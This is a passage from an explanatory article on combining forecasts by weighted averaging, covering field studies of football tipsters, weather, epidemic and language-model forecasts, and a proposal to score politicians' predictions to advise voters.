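Schurz and Thorn also applied the methods to real forecasts from a football tipping competition at Monash University in Australia. For each match, players give the probability that a team will win. The data cover 1,514 matches from the 2005 to 2012 seasons. Of the 1,072 players, Schurz and Thorn used the 31 who had predicted at least three quarters of the matches.

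| Method | Average absolute loss | Regret per match |
|---|---|---|
| Best tipster | 0.3829 | 0 |
| Imitate-the-best | 0.3875 | 0.0046 |
| Simple weighting | 0.3899 | 0.0070 |
| Exponential weights | 0.3942 | 0.0113 |

Over all 1,514 matches, exponential weights lost 17 units more than the best tipster. Its regret per match was less than a quarter of the 0.051 that the bound allows for a pool and game of this size. Imitate-the-best did better, losing only 7 units more than the best tipster, even though the leading tipster changed frequently.

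Exponential weights did worse because they reduce the weight of slightly weaker forecasters slowly. By the last match the learning rate is about 0.13, so a tipster who is 10 units behind the leader still has 26 per cent of the leader's weight. This slow adjustment protects against deceivers, but here it only worsened the results. Under squared loss the order reversed, and exponential weights did best of the three methods, finishing close behind the best tipster.

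The selection of tipsters probably helped imitate-the-best, because people who keep playing for eight seasons may be more reliable than those who leave, and an open pool would include both. The comparison also left out the plain average of the 31 tipsters, so it doesn't show whether learning from their records was better than ignoring those records.

Schurz and Thorn also tested the three methods on 20 collections of facts about real objects. In one, the task is to say which of two German cities is larger, and the forecasters are simple cues, such as whether a city has a university or a first-division football club. For each collection, they generated 100 games of 100 comparisons. Under absolute loss, imitate-the-best usually came first and exponential weights last. Under squared loss, exponential weights came first in all 20 collections and beat the best single cue in 15.

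Part of that gain comes from hedging. If a cue's forecast of 1 is right 75 per cent of the time, its average squared loss is 0.25. Forecasting 0.75 instead would cut the loss to 0.19 without any new information. Averaging cues that disagree produces intermediate forecasts like this.

### Why the plain average is hard to beat

When forecasters are similar in skill, even perfect weights would improve only slightly on the plain average.

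Suppose two weather services make independent errors that average zero, with mean squared errors of 1.00 and 1.44 (root mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.2 degrees). The best fixed mixture gives the better service 59 per cent of the weight and has a mean squared error of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for the plain average. Knowing the best weights would therefore reduce the mean squared error by only 3 per cent.

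In general, if w is the weight on one of two forecasts and w* is the best weight in hindsight,

loss(w) = loss(w*) + (w − w*)² × D,

where D is the mean squared distance between the forecasts. Because the error in the weight is squared, small mistakes hardly matter. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) provides a measurement of this effect. In half of the cases it checked, the weight was more than 0.2 away from the best in hindsight, but the median cost was only 1.2 per cent of the combined forecast's error variance.

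Short records make good weights hard to find. If the errors of the two services follow a normal distribution, the worse service has about a one in five chance of having the better record after 20 days. This chance falls to 5 per cent after about 86 days. An aggregator that reacts strongly to the first 20 days risks moving away from the right weights, and moving towards them would have brought little benefit.

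Exponential weights would also do much worse here than a plain average, while still satisfying their guarantee. In a long game they give nearly all the weight to the better service, which has a mean squared error of 1.00, whereas the plain average, which ignores the services' records, has one of only 0.61.

A simple remedy is to add the plain average to the pool as another forecaster, so that the guarantee covers it too. With ten forecasters and squared loss, the addition raises the limit on regret from 4.6 to 4.8 units over the whole game.

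The plain average somewhat resists deceivers because a good record earns them no extra influence, but it also never reduces their influence. If three of ten forecasters are deceivers, they keep 30 per cent of the weight however often they are wrong.

### Pools whose members copy each other

The plain average works well only if the forecasters' errors partly cancel. Thorn simulated groups of 10,000 players over 1,000 rounds to see what happens when the forecasters themselves imitate successful colleagues by simple weighting. He chose simple weighting because it had done better than imitate-the-best in his earlier simulations with Schurz.

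When equally skilled players answer yes-or-no questions independently, the majority answer is far more accurate than any one player's. If each of 10,000 players is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is practically never wrong. In the groups that used weighting, nearly everyone ended up copying the player with the best record, so the majority was no more accurate than that player.

The result changed when a tenth of the players were experts with an error rate of 10 per cent. Players who used weighting then lowered their own error rates to about the same level. Weighting by record therefore helps when some forecasters are better than others, but it reduces the variety that makes a crowd of equally skilled forecasters accurate. An aggregator gains little from averaging the forecasts of people who already copy the same leader.

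### Electricity, epidemics and temperature

Studies of real forecasts suggest that the gain from weighting depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) combines electricity demand forecasts based on different weather forecasts. One hour ahead, those based on Météo-France's forecasts are much better than the others and should get more weight. At 24 hours, several ways of setting the weights gave very similar results, and the plain average achieved most of the gain. The tests included weights that change over time, but the final system uses fixed weights, which were slightly better than equal weights and hardly more complex.

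Epidemic forecasters often use equal weights as well. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from many research teams. From November 2021, one of its combined forecasts was an equally weighted median. It was not always the most accurate on a given date, but it performed more consistently than the other models. The hub also produced a weighted median of the teams with the best past scores. According to *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026), two evaluations of COVID-19 mortality forecasts found that weighted combinations often beat individual models, though this is easier than beating the plain average.

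The most detailed results for exponential weights come from temperature forecasts in France. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) combined up to 11 forecasts at 33 weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. They ran a separate aggregator for each station and each lead time, from 6 to 84 hours ahead, so each had about 1,250 daily rounds. All the aggregators used squared loss.

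| Forecast | Root mean squared error (°C) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.41 |
| Best single forecast in hindsight | 1.37 |
| Method of the US National Weather Service | 1.31 |
| Exponential weights | 1.27 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 1.25 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 |

Pfitzner and colleagues found that exponential weights gave an error 10 per cent lower than the plain average did and 7 per cent lower than the best single forecast did. They chose the best single forecast in hindsight, separately for each station and lead time.

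The gradient version improves these figures to 11 and 9 per cent. It rewards forecasts for moving the average in the right direction. For example, if the aggregator forecasts 12 degrees, the outcome is 10, and two individual forecasts were 9 and 6, ordinary squared loss favours the forecast of 9 because it is off by 1 degree. The gradient version multiplies each forecast by the slope of the aggregator's loss, here 2 × (12 − 10) = 4, which gives scores of 36 and 24. The forecast of 6 has the lower score and gains more weight because it would have pulled the average down further. With the gradient version, the aggregator can compete with both the best single forecast and the best fixed mixture, but the worst-case guarantee is weaker.

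Weighting helped in this case because some forecasts in the pool were more accurate than others. One of the raw weather models had an error of 2.27 degrees, while a statistically corrected forecast from another model had an error of 1.42. Some forecasts were also biased on purpose. One, for example, gave the temperature that the day had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below. A short record is enough for an aggregator to detect that such forecasts are usually too low. Even when it used only the last 60 days, the gradient version did better than both the plain average and the best single forecast.

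The theoretical guarantee explains little of this success. If errors can reach 10 degrees, and squared errors therefore 100, the general bound for 11 forecasts and 1,250 rounds allows a regret of 3.1 per forecast, which is more than the best single forecast's mean squared error of 1.9. The sharper bound for squared loss is more useful, allowing a regret of 0.4. The actual regret was about −0.26, because averaging cancelled errors that no single forecast could avoid.

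The weights also responded slowly in this study. During about ten days one December in Chamonix, in the Alps, only two of the deliberately low forecasts came close to the real temperatures. Their weights stayed near zero because their earlier losses were so large. Basing the weights on only the last 500 days didn't help, and windows short enough to react faster raised the average error. For the same reason, a forecaster who turns deceptive after a long accurate record can cause large errors before losing its weight.

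Météo-France has used a related method, Bernstein Online Aggregation, with a 60-day window in its temperature forecasts for several years. In the study, this method did slightly better than exponential weights, and its gradient version had an error of 1.24. *AdaWeather* (2026) applies exponential weighting to probabilistic weather forecasts and shows that the best single model varies from place to place, which supports keeping separate weights for each location.

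### Combining language models

Language models can easily produce many forecasts, and here too the plain average is a strong alternative to a weighted one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent forecasts of the same question cut the squared loss sharply as the number rose from one to five, but only modestly further from five to 15. This is expected if each forecast contains independent random noise, because averaging five forecasts removes 80 per cent of the noise variance and averaging 15 removes 93 per cent. Repeated forecasts from a single system are equally skilled, so past records would give no reason to weight them differently.

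Weights can matter more when the models differ. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups. The models in each group answered the same set of more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Within each group, they compared weighted pairs of weaker models with the model that had the lowest squared loss. At least one pair matched or beat that model in 11 groups, and at least one came within 5 per cent of its loss in all 16.

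These weights came from separate training data, whereas exponential weights update after each question. The trained weights also don't have to add up to 1, so they can make a combined forecast bolder or more cautious as well as shift it towards the better model. Peng and colleagues found that correcting the individual models in this way could not generally explain the gain. Each group contained about 70 pairs on average, so one pair's success doesn't mean a typical pair would do as well.

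Adding more models did not consistently improve the results. One likely reason is that the models make similar mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aitchison and others in which forecasts from the most advanced models were often highly correlated, while weaker but more varied models added useful information. An aggregator that ranks models only by their own losses can undervalue those weaker models.

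### How to test the defence against real deceivers

These field studies pooled predictions from football tipsters, answers about city facts, and forecasts from weather, epidemic and language models. None of these sources was set up to deceive. The results show that weighting can improve on honest forecasts of uneven quality, but they don't measure how well it works against a forecaster who earns trust in order to abuse it.

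An easy first test would add artificial deceivers to a real record. For example, a program could add ten players to the 31 football tipsters, give them the match results in advance, and have them lie whenever their weight rises above a chosen level. The bound on the regret of exponential weights would rise only from 0.051 to 0.053 per match, and the test would show how close to that bound the deceivers could push the regret. Imitate-the-best, which did best on the honest record, would have no such bound.

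But real deceivers may be less well informed than these programs, or more inventive. To find out, researchers could run a forecasting tournament in separate groups, each with its own aggregator. In half of the groups, a few members would secretly earn more when the aggregator did badly, and they could see their own weights. The groups have to be separate because a deceiver who adapts to one aggregator would behave differently under another, so replaying the same forecasts through both would not compare them fairly.

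The tournament should include the plain average as one of its methods, because otherwise nobody can separate the benefit of adaptive weights from the benefit of combining forecasts. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for this reason. The tournament should also announce some high-stakes questions in advance and report the losses on them separately, because total regret can hide those losses.

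Such a tournament would have to be large. If average loss varies between similar groups with a standard deviation of 0.02, researchers would need about 16 groups per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two methods. Testing four methods, each with and without deceivers, would then require 1,280 people at ten forecasters per group. Language models instructed to mislead the aggregator could replace most of them at much lower cost, though their tactics might differ from those of people with money or reputation at stake.

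## Using the method on political claims, and who keeps the score

Weighted averaging is harder to apply to politics than to weather or football, because politicians gain from being believed and can dispute the results. Spelda and colleagues nevertheless propose using exponential weights to advise voters. An aggregator would score politicians and other opinion leaders, whom they call actors, on repeated predictions about an issue such as climate change. Its advice to voters would give more weight to the actors with better records.

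### The proposal

The main example is sea level. In each round, every actor gives a number between 0 and 1 for the claim that the sea is rising. A measurement then sets the outcome to 1 if the level rose and 0 otherwise. Each issue has its own public leaderboard, which shows each actor's cumulative loss. A politician who denies that the sea is rising is therefore making a forecast that the next measurement can contradict.

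Spelda and colleagues distinguish four types of actor. The table shows a ten-round game with one of each, in which the sea rises every round. The game uses absolute loss and η = 1.05, the learning rate for four forecasters and ten rounds. The systematic deceiver forecasts well for six rounds, until voters trust it, and then reverses its forecasts.

| Type | Description | Forecast | Weight after round 6 | Weight after round 10 |
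|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Best responder | Interprets the science correctly and turns it into useful policy | 0.9 | 46.4% | 92.8% |
| 1b. Arbitrarily unreliable | Fails to keep up with complex or changing facts | 0.6 | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| 2a. Systematic deceiver | Looks like type 1a or 1b until voters trust it, then acts against the evidence | 0.9, then 0.1 | 46.4% | 3.2% |
| 2b. Disinformer | Seeks trust without successful policies and hides failures behind more false claims | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

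The weighted forecast falls from 0.87 in round 6 to 0.51 in round 7, when the deceiver reverses. It recovers to 0.86 by round 11.

Voters could receive this forecast and vote accordingly. Those who would rather follow a person than a formula could receive each actor's share of the weight and use it as the probability of following that actor. The aggregator could also score methods of reasoning instead of people, and voters could then choose among the actors who use the best method. Spelda and colleagues suggest sending the advice privately, because people may be embarrassed to change their minds in public. They also suggest not personalising it, because that might feel like surveillance.

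Every citizen still has one vote under this proposal. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) instead applies the weights to voters, so that the votes of people who supported good choices in the past count for more.

Many political statements are not forecasts, so Spelda and colleagues also allow fact-checkers' ratings as scores. They argue that factual claims depend on implicit predictions or generalisations about the world, which can succeed or fail like explicit ones. A true statement gets 1, a false one 0, and a half-true one might get 0.5. The aggregator compares each rating with 1, so a half-true statement has an absolute loss of 0.5.

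However, a fact-check rating describes a statement an actor has already made. An average rating of 0.8 measures how truthful the actors were, but it doesn't predict whether the sea will rise. Voters who use fact-checks as scores can therefore use the probabilities of following each actor, but they have no weighted forecast to follow.

### The jury theorem

Spelda and colleagues use a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 to argue that better-advised voters lead to better elections. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each member independently chooses the correct one with probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the group decides correctly rises toward 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls as the group grows.

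With three voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 101 voters, this rises to about 0.98. If p = 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and the majority of 101 with probability 0.02.

Small differences in voters' competence can matter a great deal in a large electorate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority vote is more than 80 per cent reliable with 17 or more voters if each has a 0.6 probability of being right, but only with 1,771 or more if that probability is 0.51.

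Real voters differ in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that average competence above one half is enough to make a very large group reliable, but doesn't ensure that adding voters always helps. For example, one voter who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 55 per cent of the time. The majority is right only 75 per cent of the time.

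Voters also share evidence and listen to the same opinion leaders, so their errors are not independent. Spelda and colleagues therefore use Goodin and Spiekermann's newer version of the theorem. It defines competence as the probability of voting with the best actor, and requires independence only after accounting for the shared influences. If the average voter follows the best actor more than half the time, the majority of a large electorate almost always does.

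The election is then only as reliable as that actor. If the best actor is right 80 per cent of the time, a large electorate is also right about 80 per cent of the time.

### Testing the claims

Spelda and colleagues write that their method never makes it more likely that average competence falls below one half. Since competence here means following the best actor, this doesn't guarantee that voters are right more than half the time. Suppose the best actor on a yes-or-no question is right only 40 per cent of the time, and voters follow that actor 70 per cent of the time and vote the other way otherwise. Each voter is then right with probability

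0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

If better advice raises the 70 per cent to 90, the probability falls to 0.42. Spelda and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on the best actor usually being right. Adding a dummy forecaster that always forecasts 0.5 keeps a weighted forecast from doing much worse than chance, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to vote.

Majority voting also weakens the regret guarantee, which applies to the average voter's expected loss and not to the result of the election. If 51 per cent of the weight is on the wrong answer and every voter independently draws an actor to follow, each voter is wrong with probability 0.51, but the majority of 9,999 voters is wrong with probability 0.98. A large electorate therefore behaves like Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority vote, which can make about twice as many mistakes as the best forecaster. In the earlier game with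 two extreme deceivers, the electorate would choose wrongly in about 750 of 1,000 votes, although each deceiver is wrong in only 500.

The theorem also does not prove the claim that populists and other harmful actors "cannot manipulate" the method. It limits the aggregator's total loss relative to the best actor's, but a deceiver can still move the forecast, as in round 7 of the example, and can wait until a decisive vote to do so. Freeman and colleagues showed that actors can also gain weight by misreporting what they believe. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) uses the term "belief regret" for regret measured against the best actor's actual beliefs. Guaranteeing that this regret stays low requires an algorithm that rewards honesty.

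Even such an algorithm can't remove other reasons to mislead. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent because people dislike unexpected rain. Under squared loss, each such exaggeration adds 0.04 to the forecaster's expected loss. After 100 of these forecasts at η = 0.0745, the forecaster would typically have lost about a quarter of its weight relative to an honest colleague. A politician whose supporters enjoy exaggeration might accept that loss of weight.

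A deceiver may not need to make false forecasts. It could predict sea-level rise correctly and, once in office, block flood defences. Spelda and colleagues would let fact-checkers score actions as well as statements, but then part of the score depends on someone's judgement of the policy rather than on a measurement.

Some voters ignore predictive success. Spelda and colleagues concede that the advice is unlikely to affect the "diehard followers" of disinformers, and aim it at undecided voters instead. They point out that the rate at which voters vote with the best actor only has to stay above one half on average. If 30 per cent of voters never vote with the best actor, the others must do so more than 71 per cent of the time. If half the electorate never does, no advice to the other half can raise the average above one half.

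### Including everyone or debunking false claims

Debunking means correcting false claims after they spread, and prebunking means warning people beforehand. Spelda and colleagues treat both as attempts to exclude unreliable actors so that voters can safely follow whoever has the best record. They doubt this is possible, because people can produce false claims faster than anyone can correct them. They also consider it undemocratic to exclude actors in advance, and warn that it can stigmatise the actors' supporters and drive them towards pseudoscience. Weighting instead lets every actor compete and regain influence by predicting better.

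As evidence, they cite a 2021 field experiment by Mosleh and others, in which Twitter users who received a public correction went on to share lower-quality content. But the experiment measured what the corrected users shared, and a correction may still help other people who read it.

The other side's best reply is that a correction doesn't exclude anyone. It addresses one claim and leaves the speaker free to make others. It can also work immediately. If a politician falsely announces on the eve of an election that a polling station has closed, a correction can reach voters before they decide whether to go, whereas a lower weight for that politician would come too late.

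There is also evidence that facts can persuade people. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) acknowledges that much of the classic research was sceptical of this, but cites recent studies of policy attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and candidate preferences in which people usually moved their political views towards the evidence. If this is right, it weakens the case against debunking, but also suggests that some voters would respond to a leaderboard.

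The argument about respect is stronger against bans than against corrections. The philosopher David Estlund rejects rule by a competent few because nobody can establish who is competent beyond reasonable doubt, and those excluded could object to being ruled by others. His argument defends citizens' votes, and nobody loses a vote when an advice service excludes a persistent liar. In the sea-level example, weighting has almost the same effect as exclusion, since the disinformer ends up with only 0.02 per cent of the weight. Its advantage over a ban is that the actor's own record determines how much weight the actor loses and can later restore it.

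Weighting also can't replace fact-checking when the scores are fact-checkers' ratings, because people who distrust the corrections will probably distrust the leaderboard too. Spelda and colleagues regard the two approaches as compatible. Corrections can deal with a particular falsehood, and weights help people decide whom to believe next time.

### Disputes over the score

The regret bound holds for whatever outcomes are recorded, whether or not they are correct. If a rival leaderboard recorded that the sea did not rise in any of the ten rounds, the same algorithm would give the disinformer 99 per cent of the weight. Each leaderboard would satisfy the bound on its own record. Weighting the leaderboards by their past accuracy wouldn't settle the dispute, because measuring that accuracy would also require an agreed record of outcomes.

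Spelda and colleagues expect rival leaderboards, especially when scores come from fact-checks instead of direct measurements. They argue that not every voter has to trust the right one, and that defenders of democracy have an advantage because the attack on voters' competence has only just begun. They admit that this advantage may not last and also recommend education. They give no data on how many voters would trust the right leaderboard or its rivals.

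The choice of statements can bias a leaderboard even if every rating is correct. Suppose two politicians each make 100 statements, ten of them false. If a fact-checker examines 20 suspicious statements from the first politician and finds all ten falsehoods, that politician's average loss is 0.5. If the fact-checker picks 20 of the second politician's statements at random, the expected average loss is 0.1. Spelda and colleagues therefore require comparable statements from all actors in each round. They note that a scoreboard of environmental claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact doesn't meet this condition.

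The mix of topics also affects the weights. Suppose politician A loses 0.1 on each inflation question and 0.4 on each crime question, while B does the reverse. With 80 inflation questions and 20 crime questions, A ends up with 98.6 per cent of the weight at η = 0.235. If the numbers of questions are swapped, B does. Separate leaderboards for each issue avoid this problem, but voters in an election must choose one person for all issues. They then have to decide how much each issue matters to them, which they can't learn from any record of forecasts.

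Some claims are too vague to score. For example, "The danger from rising seas is exaggerated" could refer to the speed of the rise, the damage or the cost of preventing it. Spelda and colleagues acknowledge that many policy questions don't fit a prediction game, and that even the effect of a welfare law on poverty is hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for presidential elections, where it may be unclear whether the correct candidate is the one who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences.

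Announcing precise questions in advance, along with the data source that will settle them, would prevent many disputes. But politicians may refuse to answer. If the aggregator assigns them its own loss for each round they miss, a politician who never answers will have the same record as the aggregator, which is usually close to the best actor's. The leaderboard should therefore show how many questions each actor has answered, and should not give a probability of following anyone who has made no forecast.

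Results may also arrive too late to be useful. A pool of ten forecasters needs 461 rounds to reach a regret bound of 0.05 per round, which would take 461 years with annual measurements or about 38 years with monthly ones. More frequent questions produce a record sooner, but next month's sea level is weak evidence of whether a coastal policy will work over 50 years.

### What a trial would have to measure

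Spelda and colleagues report no trial. An undated copy of the publisher's page for their paper lists no citations, and no published reply or trial appears to have followed.

Research on prebunking offers a possible design. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-generated articles and chatbot conversations meant to counter election misinformation. They preregistered the study and surveyed 5,432 registered US voters shortly before the 2024 election, with a second wave of 4,385 shortly afterwards.

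A trial of weighted advice could randomly assign voters to receive the weighted forecast, the probabilities of following each actor, corrections of false claims, a plain average of the forecasts, or nothing. It would have to measure both how often people vote with the best predictor and how often they are right, since the first can rise while the second falls. It should also compare the accuracy of each group's majority with the average accuracy of its members, because advice that leads everyone to make the same mistakes can make individuals more accurate without making the majority more accurate.

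Even a small improvement could matter in a close election, but detecting it takes many people. If about half the voters choose correctly without advice, a trial needs some 4,400 people per group, or about 22,000 for five groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points. Researchers would need to report the results separately for committed followers of disinformers. Some participants should also see a rival leaderboard, as they probably would in a real campaign.

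To learn how politicians would react to being scored, which a survey experiment can't show, researchers could introduce leaderboards in randomly chosen regions and compare local politicians there with those elsewhere over several elections. They would have to record whether politicians forecast more accurately, avoid precise questions or attack the scorekeepers, and whether those with good records still act on their forecasts once in office.
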